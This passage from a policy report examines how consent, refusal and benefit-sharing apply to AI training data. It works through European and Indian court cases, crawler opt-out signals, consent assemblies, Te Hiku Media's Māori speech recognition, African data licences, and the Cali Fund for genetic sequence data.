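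It is also unclear how much of the training process Article 4 covers. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German collecting society for songwriters, in a case about nine well-known songs whose lyrics ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. The court accepted that Article 4 could cover the copies a developer makes to prepare a dataset. But it held that OpenAI's models themselves contained copies of the lyrics, and that the exception does not cover these copies because they go beyond analysis. It also held OpenAI, not the user who typed the prompt, responsible for the output. The judgment was open to appeal. It offers little to someone whose blog post appeared online once, because models rarely memorise such text.

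The EU's Court of Justice has not yet ruled on training. In *Like Company v. Google*, its first generative AI case, a Hungarian publisher complains that Google's Gemini chatbot used its articles. Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who proposes a ruling before the judges decide, gave his opinion on November 3, 2026. He advised the judges not to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Gemini had trained on these articles (Court of Justice of the EU, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He added that Article 4 generally permits training, although *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) describes some of his views on the hypothetical questions as provisional.

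He did want the judges to decide what a chatbot may do with an article it fetches to answer a question. Anyone may repeat the article's facts, but in his view a chatbot can infringe a press publisher's rights by getting around a paywall or another effective barrier, or by reusing the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original.

The publisher's example looks weak under this test. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a user asked Gemini to summarise an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Gemini gave the exact dimensions of a pool that the article never mentioned, and Szpunar thought the answer did not appear to infringe. But he rejected Google's argument that publishers who leave articles free to read have implicitly licensed chatbots to reuse them. If the judges agree, publishers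 will have a claim over some of the AI answers that keep readers away, even where they have no claim over training.

A right to refuse is of little use to a publisher that would lose too much by exercising it. In 2025, for example, a publisher that wanted to keep its text out of Google's AI Overviews had to accept a less detailed listing in ordinary search results or leave them altogether. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that Szpunar assumes publishers can bargain, although no competition authority has found that they can. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* warns that a rash decision could push Europe into paying foreign multinationals for licensed AI services without settling whether creators consent or how they share the revenue.

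### Training abroad

Indian law has no general fair use rule, but it allows "fair dealing" with a work for listed purposes, including private use and research. The news agency ANI sued OpenAI in Delhi for training on its reports, and asked the court to order OpenAI to stop while the case continued. Justice Amit Bansal refused on July 24, 2026. Srivastava reports in *OpenAI did not violate copyright laws by using ANI news* that Bansal held that storing the news for training was fair dealing, that ChatGPT's answers were not substantially similar to ANI's articles, and that ANI had not shown any memorisation. He also thought an order would hurt Indian AI developers and millions of users. Thyagarajan adds in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that Bansal considered language models economically unviable if developers needed licences from many sources.

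This was an interim order, so ANI can still win at trial. It has also appealed, arguing that the judge in effect imported American fair use into Indian law, which provides only for fair dealing (Business Standard, *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling*, 2026).

OpenAI won on fair dealing but is contesting Bansal's holding that Indian copyright law applied because OpenAI had accessed the articles from India. Business Standard's *OpenAI challenges Indian copyright law's reach over AI training done abroad* (2026) describes a November 21 filing in which the company argues that merely accessing content is not infringement and that Indian law does not cover training on servers abroad. ANI replies that the training begins when OpenAI takes material from ANI's website in India. The court was due to hear the appeal on December 5, 2026.

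If OpenAI is right, Indian publishers may have to sue in the country where the training took place, subject to its copyright exceptions, and developers can choose where to train. The photo agency Getty Images faced this problem in London in 2025. It dropped its claim over the training of Stability AI's image generator because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. The Nagoya Protocol has a similar gap for laboratories abroad.

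The EU has tried to close this gap through its AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rightsholders' reservations. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, explains that a country's copyright law usually applies to copying done there, whereas the AI Act attempts to cover any model available to users in the EU, even if it was trained elsewhere. He considers the legal position uncertain. Still, a rule about selling models may be more useful to a publisher than one about copying, because a developer can move its servers more easily than it can give up European customers.

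### Platforms and their users

Users of a social network normally keep the copyright in their posts and grant the company a broad licence, which lets it train on the posts or sell access to them. In 2024, Judge Alsup dismissed X's lawsuit against Bright Data, a firm that scraped public posts. He reasoned that X was trying to set up its own copyright system over work that belonged to its users. When Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025, it relied on its terms of service and the burden on its servers instead of copyright.

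The platform's power is mostly practical, and comes from its control over access to the posts.

A person who joined a forum in 2012 could not have known that her posts would train a chatbot, although platforms say that users agreed to this in the terms of service. If the terms were revised years later, accepting them may be the only way to keep her account. Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *From Clicks to Consensus*, argue that consent notices handle this kind of reuse badly, because users are asked when their data is collected and cannot consent to a use that nobody has thought of yet. Under the Nagoya Protocol, by contrast, permission depends on a stated use. A company that collected a plant for a botanical garden would normally need new permission to make a drug from it.

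Data-protection law also gives some users the right to object to the use of their personal data. In the EU, a company needs one of six legal bases to process personal data, even if the data is public. Consent is one, but developers mostly rely on "legitimate interests", which lets them use the data without permission unless people's rights outweigh the company's reasons. People can object when a company relies on this basis. In May 2025 a higher court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users, partly because Meta had offered them a way to object.

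This right protects people rather than work. It can cover the nurse's photo of her friends, but not a short story that identifies nobody, and it provides no payment for ordinary use. The United States has no general federal equivalent.

### Material that nobody can withhold

Much of the web falls outside all of these rights. The US Supreme Court held in 1991 that anyone could copy the names and numbers in a telephone directory, however much work the publisher had put into collecting them. Copyright requires some creativity, not just effort, which is a serious obstacle for people who want to treat data as labour. Copyright also generally excludes very short phrases, such as "great tacos, slow service", and an artist's style. An illustrator can object if a developer copies her pictures, but not merely because a model produces pictures in her style.

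Openly licensed work is under copyright, but its authors have already given permission to use it, often with conditions. Wikipedia's licence, for example, requires anyone who publishes an adapted version to share it on the same terms. These conditions may not bind AI developers, who don't need the licence if training is fair use in the United States or falls under Article 4 in Europe.

An oil company always has someone to ask for permission and to pay, usually the state, but no institution has that role for facts, brief comments and freely licensed text. A royalty based on copyright would therefore go to some contributors but not to others whose work was just as useful to the model.

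### Robots.txt and licensing signals

Holders who have a right to refuse need a way to signal their refusal to crawlers. The oldest is robots.txt, a file dating from 1994 that lists crawlers and the pages each should avoid. A site can use it to allow Google's search crawler and refuse the one OpenAI uses for training, but the owner has to know the crawlers' names. In a 2024 Amsterdam case, news publishers had listed several AI crawlers in their files, and the court held that this did not reserve their rights against a company whose crawler they had not listed.

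Newer signals describe the use as well as the visitor.

| Signal | What a site owner can state |
|---|---|
| robots.txt | Which crawlers may fetch which pages |
| TDMRep | That the owner reserves mining rights under EU law, with a link to licence terms |
| Cloudflare's content signals | Separate answers for search, AI answers and AI training |
| Really Simple Licensing | A price or other terms, such as a fee for each crawl or each AI answer |

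None of these stops a crawler by itself. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign, and held that ignoring it did not amount to breaking through a technical lock. A server can block a crawler by refusing to send the page. Under Szpunar's test, a chatbot that gets around an effective barrier of this kind may infringe regardless of what its answer contains.

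All four signals must also be set by whoever runs the website, who may not be the person who objects. A photographer cannot edit the robots.txt file of a newspaper that bought her picture, or of a fan site that copied it. She would have to persuade each site's owner, and the newspaper may prefer to sell a licence. Under prior informed consent, the company must instead find the provider and explain its plans.

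### One refusal among millions

A novelist who keeps her books out of a training set achieves far less than a community that keeps its ore in the ground by refusing a mine. Ten novels of 100,000 words each come to about 1.3 million tokens, or one in nearly 8 million of the tokens in a 10-trillion-token training set. The developer would not notice the loss, and the model could still compete with her, as it could with the illustrators who refused to license their pictures.

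Large groups have more power. Kyi and colleagues cite research by Vincent and others on "data leverage", which includes strikes and poisoning. In a strike, users withhold their data together. In poisoning, they supply data that damages the system. But a strike needs many people to keep it up, and any of them can sell their work to the developer in the meantime.

Refusal also fails to protect privacy when other people supply the same information. Someone who never posts online can still appear in her friends' photos and her sister's stories. In a 2019 study of Twitter, Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell estimated that posts by a person's contacts could provide about 95% of the accuracy attainable in predicting what she would write next. Meta told European users that even if they opted out, information about them could still enter training through other people's posts.

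### Changing one's mind

If a person withdraws permission before training, the developer can delete her work from the dataset. After training, no particular set of parameters holds her work, so the only sure way to remove it is to retrain the model without it. For a frontier model, that is far too expensive to do for one person.

Cheaper "unlearning" methods adjust a trained model until it stops producing the unwanted material, but they can hide knowledge without removing it. In a 2024 study, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested models that retained 21% of what they were supposed to forget. The figure rose to 83% after the researchers compressed the models by storing each parameter less precisely, a routine step that makes models cheaper to run. A developer can also filter a chatbot's answers but cannot recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

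Regulators can order a company to delete its models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app Everalbum delete face-recognition models that it had built with users' photos without proper consent. But Everalbum was a small company, and regulators are unlikely to order the deletion of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users because a few of them withdraw permission. For most people, withdrawing permission can affect only the next model. Similarly, a community that signs a mining agreement cannot recover ore that has already been extracted, but it may be able to stop further mining.

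### What creative workers want

Campaigners often demand "consent, credit and compensation" for people whose work trains AI. The slogan comes from resource politics or a closely related field. According to Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025), Monica Boṭa-Moisin coined it in 2017 to protect Indigenous peoples' cultural property. For their paper, *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, they asked 20 creative workers what they thought of the idea: seven artists or designers, seven programmers or engineers, and six writers.

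All 20 people wanted to be paid if a model was trained on their work, though many employees thought their salary covered this while they stayed in the job. Almost all wanted to be asked first, told how long a company would keep their work, and given time to respond. The exceptions were employees who considered the work their employer's property.

They were more divided about credit. Some wanted recognition, while others thought they were too little known for it to matter, or that their company should have it. A few preferred anonymity because they could not control what a model made from their work. One designer said he would be furious if a far-right group generated images with a model trained on his work.

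The interviews also show how weak workplace consent can be. One software engineer said that his company could do anything with his code, so there was no point in objecting. Free, prior and informed consent is supposed to exclude this sort of pressure. A worker who fears losing her job can be fully informed and still not be free to refuse.

Several people said their answer depended on how good the models were. One programmer was comfortable with training only because the tools were not yet powerful enough to threaten his job. He said this before AI wrote most of the leading labs' code, so he might have withdrawn his permission within two years. Kyi and colleagues conclude that asking for permission only once, at the start, could harm workers.

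The sample is small, with an average age of about 29, and the researchers recruited people through their own contacts and a freelancing site. The interviews are therefore better evidence of the reasons people give than of how common each view is.

Those reasons suggest that the right to refuse and the right to be paid need not belong to the same person. One writer complained that publishers could profit from derivatives of work she had sold while she got nothing. A 2022 Belgian law addresses a similar complaint about streaming and video-sharing services. Authors and performers who have transferred their exclusive rights to a producer keep a right to payment from the service. They cannot sign this right away, and collecting societies exercise it for them. Advocate General Szpunar considers this separation compatible with EU law in principle, though he objects to some details and says that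 authors must remain able to allow the use for free (Court of Justice of the EU, *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation*, 2026). The law does not cover AI training, but a similar one could give a right to payment to employees and freelancers who can no longer refuse.

### Consent assemblies

If one person's refusal has no effect, people might decide together. Kyi and colleagues propose "consent assemblies", modelled on the citizens' assemblies that Ireland has used to debate abortion and same-sex marriage. Nobody has yet run one. In their design, it would work as follows:

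1. A regulator or company submits a written request that explains what it wants to do with the data, why, and what the effects might be.
2. An independent body, such as a data-protection authority, invites a random sample of the population. For existing citizens' assemblies this means 10,000 to 30,000 people.
3. From those who volunteer, a second lottery picks a panel, typically of 30 to 200, that matches the population in age, sex and income, and also in attitudes to privacy.
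4. The members hear from the company, regulators, lawyers and campaigners, then discuss the request with a neutral facilitator.
5. They consent, refuse, or set conditions, ideally after negotiating with the company.

Each assembly would consider a purpose, such as advertising, and might set different rules for different kinds of organisation. Dividing the work by purpose keeps the number of assemblies manageable, which matters because a large one can take 100 people about 20 days.

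The proposal provides much of what terms of service leave out. Assembly members would decide before the use begins, with time to understand it, and none of them would lose an account or a job by saying no. Assemblies also tend to reach agreement. Kyi and colleagues cite a study in which three-quarters of the policies that past assemblies proposed had the support of more than 90% of members. But those assemblies mostly recommended public policy, and it may be harder to agree on whether a company can use other people's work.

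Prior informed consent belongs to a community that already exists and has its own way of making decisions, whereas a lottery has to create the group. For training data, it is unclear who should be in that group. Existing assemblies exclude people with a personal or professional interest in the question, so a panel on training might have no novelists or illustrators. If they could join, they would be a small minority. Kyi and colleagues suggest that groups with special concerns, such as marginalised communities, could make separate decisions. Writers might qualify, but then they could refuse on behalf of a translator who wanted to license her work.

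Governments would also have to make an assembly's decision binding, since most citizens' assemblies only advise. France's president promised to pass on the proposals of a 2019–20 climate assembly unfiltered, but then rejected or weakened many of them. Even a binding refusal in France would not stop a developer from training in California, unless the law also kept the resulting model off the French market.

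## Do the rules fit Indigenous and small-language communities better?

Benefit-sharing rules should suit data from Indigenous and small-language communities at least as well as any other training data. Many Indigenous peoples don't need a consent assembly, because they already have trustees, elders and customary rules about who may share a song or a family history. Some also have more bargaining power than a novelist, because developers have few other sources for the material they hold. isiXhosa has about 8 million native speakers in South Africa, but Rajab, Aremu and colleagues count only about 61 hours of publicly available speech in the language in *The Esethu Framework* (2025).

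### Joining benefit-sharing to data justice

*Preventing AI Extractivism* (Schulz and Loewen-Colón, 2026) argues for "braiding" Indigenous data justice with access and benefit-sharing (ABS) to strengthen the governance of AI data. Each has something the other lacks. ABS has treaties, national authorities and a fixed procedure that requires consent before use and a contract on the benefits. The Nagoya Protocol also covers traditional knowledge associated with a genetic resource, and requires governments to take a community's customary laws into account.

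However, the Protocol might cover a healer's account of a medicinal plant, but not a lullaby she sang on the same tape. It also relies on governments, which may not share a community's priorities. Advocates of Indigenous data sovereignty hold that a people itself should govern data about its members, lands and culture, wherever it is stored and for as long as it is used.

Under a rule that combined the two, a company wanting to build a speech recogniser would have to find the community, explain the product, follow the community's own decision process and agree on what to give in return. It would have to ask again if it later wanted to use the recordings to imitate people's voices. The main difficulty would be checking that companies complied. Few countries have managed to track plants after they leave the provider, and audio files cross borders without a permit or shipment for officials to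 inspect.

### The CARE principles

The best-known statement of Indigenous data sovereignty is a set of four principles called CARE, which Carroll and colleagues (2020) presented in an academic journal. An international group of Indigenous data networks developed them:

- **Collective benefit.** The people as a whole should gain from the use of the data.
- **Authority to control.** They should decide how others collect, store and use it.
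- **Responsibility.** Those who work with the data should show how their work supports the people, and help them build up skills of their own.
- **Ethics.** The people's own view of harm and benefit should count at every stage, including later uses.

The CARE principles were a response to the earlier FAIR principles, under which researchers make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* argues that such principles focus on making data easier to share and ignore history and differences in power. A well-labelled archive in a standard format could meet every FAIR principle even if a missionary had made the recordings in secret.

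An archive can follow both FAIR and CARE. FAIR allows a repository to require permission, so the archive could publish a catalogue and let the community decide on each request. CARE conflicts more directly with open licences like Wikipedia's, which give everyone the same permission in advance. Neither set of principles is law, so CARE can guide researchers who choose to follow it but gives a community no way to stop a developer who refuses.

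### How Te Hiku Media built a speech recogniser

Te Hiku Media is a Māori radio station in Kaitaia, a poor rural town in the far north of New Zealand, and is collectively owned by five tribes, or iwi. Since 1990 it has built up a large archive of broadcasts and interviews in te reo Māori, the Māori language. Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022) describes how its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, got the tribes' permission to digitise the archive. He and his partner, the engineer Keoni Mahelona, decided not to put the archive on YouTube or Facebook, whose terms would have let the companies reuse it, so Te Hiku built its own platform.

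Te Hiku then needed transcripts, but few people knew the language well enough to write them. Many more could read a sentence aloud, and a recording of a known sentence trains a speech recogniser just as well. So it ran a competition in which the community group that submitted the most recordings would win $5,000. In ten days, about 2,500 people recorded 310 hours of speech, or roughly seven minutes each. The prize works out at about $16 per hour of speech, so money can explain only part of the response. One contributor, who recorded 4,000 phrases, said Te Hiku had promised to look after the audio while people kept ownership of it.

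The first model, which Te Hiku built on open-source software from Mozilla, was 86% accurate. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, report that the model's word error rate, roughly the share of words it gets wrong, later fell from 27% to 10% on Te Hiku's own test. The 86% figure probably comes from a different test, since it implies an error rate of 14%. Over the same period, the training data grew from about 400 to 5,000 hours, though some of it was English or synthetic. Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) gives accuracies of 92% for Māori and 82% for speech mixing Māori and English.

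Community control also affected what Te Hiku counted as a good model. Speakers in the far north often pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* (to listen) sounds like "hakarongo". One new version of the model had a lower error rate overall but began to misspell such words, turning *whakamua* (forward) into "haka mua", which is gibberish. Te Hiku's language specialists refused to release it, and the engineers fixed the fault partly by adding about 90 hours of recordings with more regional variety. A company that looked only at the average error rate might have released the faulty version, even though it misspelled the speech of people whose voices had trained it.

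### Guardianship instead of ownership

Jones has turned down several companies that offered to commercialise Te Hiku's data, partly for historical reasons. From 1867, the colonial government made English the only language of instruction for Māori children, and schools beat pupils for speaking te reo Māori. The share of Māori who spoke it later fell from 90% to 12% within a generation. Jones objected that companies would now take the language and "sell it back to us as a service". In Context's *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages* (2023), he also said that Māori should decide whether Apple's assistant Siri speaks Māori. A higher royalty would not give them that decision.

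Te Hiku's licence is based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. In *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (2022), the broadcaster describes itself as the caretaker of the recordings, not the owner. It does not release Māori data openly, and decides on each request according to Māori custom. Any benefit must go back to the source of the data. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* adds that the licence prohibits using the tools for discrimination or surveillance. Another version, Te Hiku Media's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, forbids customers of its transcription service from using the service to build Māori datasets or language models.

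These terms are vague by the standards of a mining contract. They set no royalty rate, and a foreign company could not easily predict what Māori custom would allow. The Pulitzer Center reported in 2022 that no other organisation had used the licence and that people doubted whether it was enforceable. However, Digital.govt.nz's *Sharing cultural content made with the Lab* names it as the default for Māori cultural content made with a New Zealand government lab. The licence has practical force because Te Hiku controls access to the recordings and tools through its own servers. Anyone who wants them has to ask, and Te Hiku can cut off a customer who breaks the rules. Most people whose work is online cannot restrict access in this way.

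### Scraped Māori audio

In September 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a free tool for speech recognition that it had trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Māori accounted for 1,381 of those hours, which is 0.2% of the total but more than four times what Te Hiku had collected in its competition.

In *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues (2023) criticised the release on Te Hiku's behalf. As Willison (2023) quotes them, they asked where OpenAI had got Indigenous data, who had given it access, and who had given it the right to make something from the data and release the result to everyone. According to Best of AI's summary of the post, Te Hiku also adapted Whisper to Māori and New Zealand English as an experiment and got much better results, but said it would not use such a model in its own services. It refused because of how the developer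 had obtained the audio.

Te Hiku refuses to share its own data freely, though it built its first recogniser on Mozilla's free software. Mozilla chose to give that software away, and Te Hiku complains that nobody asked Māori to make the same choice. It also argues in its licence that open release mainly helps those who already have the money and computers to use it.

In the discussion *Māori language governance & removal* on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, a user asked for Whisper to be retrained without Māori. Only OpenAI had the audio, so only OpenAI could do this. One participant suggested blocking the internal marker that makes Whisper write in Māori, but that would change only one copy and wouldn't remove what it had learned. Mahelona replied that Te Hiku did not want the audio, only to know what it was and where it came from. A developer could give that information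 without paying anything or retraining a model.

### Two African licences

Researchers in Africa have tried to write benefit-sharing into standard licences. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License, or NOODL, starts from an ordinary open licence but requires users in rich countries to provide whatever benefit a dataset's provider has asked for before they use the data. That benefit could be money, computing power, training or a role for local researchers. Tarkowski (2026), in *NOODL*, found that the licence covered only one dataset, of speech in Dholuo, a Kenyan language with about 5 million speakers. People who helped create the dataset chose the licence in workshops.

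Lelapa AI, a South African research lab, thought NOODL was wrong to group developing countries together, because there are inequalities between them too. Its own Esethu licence, which was inspired by NOODL, instead separates Africa from everywhere else.

| | Nwulite Obodo | Esethu |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays or contributes | Any user in a high-income country | Non-African companies that use the data commercially |
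| Who is exempt | Users in all other countries | Non-commercial researchers everywhere, and African companies |
| What they owe | A benefit chosen by the dataset's provider | A licence fee |
| What returns to speakers | Whatever the provider negotiates | Paid work on new recordings |

Under NOODL, a university in Norway would owe something but a Chinese AI company would not, because the World Bank did not class China as a high-income country when Tarkowski wrote. He considers this a flaw, since the licence is a response to concentrated power in AI and some of the largest developers are Chinese. Under Esethu, the university could use a dataset for research without charge, while the Chinese company would have to pay. This avoids the problem Tarkowski describes, but it requires a definition of an African company. Esethu includes firms registered and headquartered in Africa, and firms elsewhere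 if Africans hold the largest share.

Esethu's first dataset contains ten hours of isiXhosa read by eight people. They received a fee but get no royalty when a company licenses the dataset. All the proceeds must fund more recordings in isiXhosa or another African language, so no one has to calculate what each voice added to a model.

Rajab and colleagues project that the fees could expand the dataset from 10 hours to 893 in a year. That looks far too optimistic. They assume that monthly revenue starts at 1% of what the dataset cost to make and grows by 20% each quarter:

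first-year revenue = 3 × (1% + 1.2% + 1.44% + 1.73%) ≈ 16% of the original cost

At the original cost per hour, that would pay for less than two more hours of speech. The projection could come true only if recording became far cheaper or revenue were much higher.

The value of the data to a buyer is also uncertain. A free model from Meta already recognised isiXhosa with a word error rate of 35.6%, and training it further on the new recordings reduced this to 31%. The test used only 40 minutes of speech from two people, so the gain could easily differ in other tests. Still, a company that did not want to pay could start from the free model and record a few speakers itself.

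### The 2024 WIPO treaty

In May 2024, the member states of the UN agency WIPO adopted a Treaty on Intellectual Property, Genetic Resources and Associated Traditional Knowledge. According to IISD, a research institute, the treaty requires patent applicants to disclose when they have based an invention on genetic resources or the traditional knowledge associated with them. They must name the country the resource came from, or the people who provided the knowledge, if they know. A rule like this would have required South Africa's research council to mention the San in its Hoodia patent.

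The treaty requires neither consent nor payment, and governments generally may not cancel a patent just because the applicant failed to make the required disclosure. It takes effect three months after 15 countries have joined. Peru ratified it on July 8, 2026, and WIPO's notice of that date shows that still fewer than 15 countries had joined.

Even then, the treaty would hardly affect training data. A developer that scrapes Māori radio is not applying for a patent, and a radio interview is usually not knowledge about a genetic resource. The treaty might matter if someone used a model to find a drug in published accounts of healing plants and then tried to patent it. The same WIPO committee handles songs and stories in separate talks. ABS Canada's *68th WIPO General Assembly* (2026) notes that the committee took 24 years to produce this first treaty.

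### Who speaks for a language

Nobody can sign an agreement covering all of te reo, the Māori language. Te Hiku answers to five tribes, but 84% of those tribes' members live outside the far north, and there are many other Māori tribes. Keegan, a Māori researcher who helped build a synthetic voice, wants three different tribes to be its guardians instead of his university.

Identifying the community is harder for languages with millions of speakers. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) lists several groups that might count as the community behind African language data, including holders of traditional knowledge, linguists, local AI developers and people who post online. Digital Watch's *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African NLP Ecosystems* reports that Melissa Omino, who helped write NOODL, similarly distinguishes the people who keep a language alive from those who make the datasets. The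 dataset makers usually do the negotiating, and NOODL cannot force a provider to consult the people who keep the language alive. Under the published extracts of Esethu's commercial agreement, its two parties can decide where the money goes without a vote by isiXhosa speakers.

Physical resources raise the same problem. The Hoodia agreement left out the Nama and Damara, and companies often dispute which villages a mine affects. But when a tribe owns land collectively, no single member can sell it. A language is harder to withhold because every fluent speaker knows all of it. If Te Hiku refuses a company, the company can pay other speakers to record themselves, as Duolingo did when it began working with Māori speakers.

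A collective veto would have to bind individual speakers. That seems reasonable for a tribe's sacred chants or genealogies, which one member may have no authority to share. It is much harder to justify for everyday speech, because the community could then stop a Māori teacher in Auckland from selling recordings of her own voice. Many people who speak these languages are also not members of the community. In South Africa, isiXhosa has more second-language speakers (about 11 million) than native speakers.

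### Material already online

Researchers, governments and churches recorded Indigenous peoples without consent for generations. UBC Indigenous Initiatives' *AI Reflections* (2025) points out that institutions later published and digitised much of this material, so crawlers have probably collected it. If the copyright in an old recording has not expired, it often belongs to whoever made the recording. A university that recorded community members' grandparents may therefore have a legal claim over the recordings when the community has none.

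Governments faced a similar difficulty with seeds and plants that botanical gardens had collected before the Convention on Biological Diversity. But a garden can still refuse to hand out its old specimens, while nobody can withdraw songs already in training datasets. For scraped material, a pooled fund may be more practical than contracts. The Cali Fund, a UN fund for payments from users of digital genetic data, reserves part of its money for Indigenous peoples without tracing each genetic sequence to a particular people.

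### Developers abroad

Michael Running Wolf, a Native American AI researcher, told Context that federally recognised tribes in the United States can restrict data collection on their reservations but not beyond them. He added that companies have no legal obligation to pay communities for their data. A licence can bind a company that signs it to get a dataset, but not one that scrapes the same voices from a video site under a copyright exception.

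A mining company that breaks its promises to a community can lose its mine. An AI developer may never visit the community, so the closest equivalent penalty is losing access to customers there, and a small language community is rarely a market that a large company would fear losing.

Māori have more success with their own government. Kukutai (2024) notes that the law recognises te reo as a *taonga*, or treasure, that belongs to the Māori people. This recognition follows a claim under the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi between Māori and the British Crown, so the duty it creates falls on the state, not OpenAI. In the slides *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, Mahelona (2022) credits another treaty claim, for a share of the radio spectrum used for 4G phones, with funding Te Hiku's speech research. Spectrum is much more like ore than a recording is, because two networks cannot use the same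 frequency in the same place without interference, and the government decides who gets it.

### The cost of refusing

Refusing to supply speech can harm a community's language, whereas a community that turns down a mine loses jobs and income but keeps its land. If phones, search engines and assistants work only in English, people, especially the young, have another reason to use English. Kevin Scannell, who develops technology for Irish, told the Pulitzer Center that a good website is not enough, because people need their language on the phones they already carry. Jones accepts that Te Hiku may eventually have to work with large technology companies for this reason.

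Refusal may not keep a language out of foreign products either. Wananga's *AI and te ao Māori* describes an American pocket device that translates spoken Māori and was apparently designed without Māori involvement. When a developer can get a rough version of a language from the web, a community that withholds its best recordings risks leaving people with a worse product. The community can avoid this only by offering a good alternative, as Te Hiku did.

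Few communities could do what Te Hiku did. It had decades of recordings, thousands of volunteers, government grants and a language whose alphabet and sounds resemble English closely enough for existing software to work. The Makah, on the Pacific coast of North America, have only around a dozen speakers. A single word in their language can express a whole English sentence, which standard methods may not handle. No company could build a good Makah speech recogniser without these speakers, so they could effectively veto one, but they would need a great deal of outside help to build one themselves.

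Communities with related languages can help each other by sharing data. A researcher in the Cook Islands started from Te Hiku's Māori data and reached about 70% accuracy with only tens of hours of local speech. Because data is non-rival, Te Hiku could share it and still have all of it, which the owner of an ore deposit could not do.

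## What happened when benefit-sharing reached copyable genetic data?

Te Hiku can decide who uses its recordings because it keeps them on its own servers. Most published genetic data sits on public servers, where anyone can download it without asking or paying. Governments have spent ten years looking for a way to make companies share what they gain from this data. Their effort is the closest existing test of benefit-sharing for something people can copy without using it up.

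Digital sequence information (DSI) means genetic sequences and related data in digital form, which researchers can use without the physical sample. Like writing, a DNA sequence can be copied without taking anything from the source. The parallel is imperfect because a company that uses scraped writing can take customers from the writer, while using a plant's genome does the plant no similar harm. The genetic case is therefore better evidence on whether anyone can collect payment for copied data than on whether payment is owed.

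### How sequences escaped the contracts

Under the Nagoya Protocol, a company that wants a Malaysian plant needs a permit and a contract. Suppose a botanist obtains both, sequences the plant's genome and puts the result in a public database, as scientific journals usually require. A Swiss company can then download one gene, order a synthetic copy and grow it in yeast without ever touching the plant. The contract binds only the botanist. Moderna similarly designed its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020 from a sequence that Chinese scientists had put online, without waiting for a sample of the virus.

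Lawyers disagreed about whether the treaties covered genetic sequence data. The Convention on Biological Diversity defines genetic material as material containing "functional units of heredity", and countries with large biotechnology industries argued that a computer file is not material. Many developing countries replied that the Nagoya Protocol covers research on a resource's genetic composition, which a sequence describes. The governments took up the question in 2016.

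Makowska-Curran (2026) writes in *From global biodiversity commitments to local action*, a London School of Economics (LSE) working paper, that physical samples are excludable in the economic sense because a country can control access to them, while sequences in public databases largely are not. She notes that Brazil, India and Malaysia have extended their national laws to sequences from their territory, but that enforcement is limited because the databases pool data from the whole world.

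A country's one chance to keep control is to make the botanist promise not to publish the sequence. That protects its bargaining position but keeps the data from every other scientist, including the country's own.

### Why scientists opposed permits

One proposal was to extend the Protocol's permission requirement from samples to sequences. Many biologists objected that this would make ordinary research impossible. A biologist who finds an unfamiliar gene usually starts by comparing it with millions of published sequences, most of which turn out to be irrelevant. If 10,000 of those sequences needed permits and each application took an hour, the paperwork would take one person working full time about five years.

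It is also often unclear whose permission a user would need, because related species share long stretches of DNA and many species live in several countries. A company refused by one government could look for the same gene in a sequence from another, much as an AI developer refused by an illustrator could train on someone else's work in the same style. Providers would therefore tend to have to match the least demanding terms on offer.

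Permits would also have required databases to check who each user was and what they planned to do with the data, whereas the main public databases allow anonymous downloads. Scientists in poorer countries would have faced the same checks, often with less administrative help. These were predictions, since nobody had tried permits on that scale, but they fit the Protocol's record with physical samples, where non-commercial researchers do much of the paperwork.

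Developing countries replied that companies used open databases to avoid sharing benefits. Both sides could be right as long as access and payment depended on each other, but the eventual compromise separated the two.

### One payment for all sequences

In December 2022, governments agreed to set up a shared system for digital sequence information (DSI) and accepted that tracing every sequence was impractical. They did not define DSI, as the legal site Völkerrechtsblog points out. On November 2, 2024, at a conference in Cali, Colombia, they adopted the rules for the system and its fund.

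The Cali Fund leaves the databases free and open. It asks companies in industries that depend on genetic data to pay a share of their total profit or revenue, regardless of which sequences they used or where those came from. The Plant Treaty's 0.5% option avoids tracing in much the same way, but it applies only after a breeder signs a contract for seed, whereas nobody has to sign anything to download a sequence.

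The Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Guide for Parties* lists seven sectors:

- pharmaceuticals;
- food and health supplements;
- cosmetics;
- animal and plant breeding;
- biotechnology;
- laboratory equipment for sequencing and for using DSI;
- information, scientific and technical services related to DSI, including those that use AI.

Only large companies are expected to pay. A company counts as large if it meets two of three thresholds, averaged over three years: $20 million in assets, $50 million in annual sales and $5 million in annual profit. Universities, public databases and public research bodies are exempt. A large company can choose between two rates, so it will normally pay the lower amount:

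yearly payment = the smaller of (1% × profit) and (0.1% × revenue)

The revenue-based and profit-based payments are equal when profit is 10% of revenue. A drug maker with $1 billion in sales and $250 million in profit would pay $1 million, based on revenue. A seed company with the same sales and $40 million in profit would pay $400,000, based on profit, and would owe nothing in a year with no profit.

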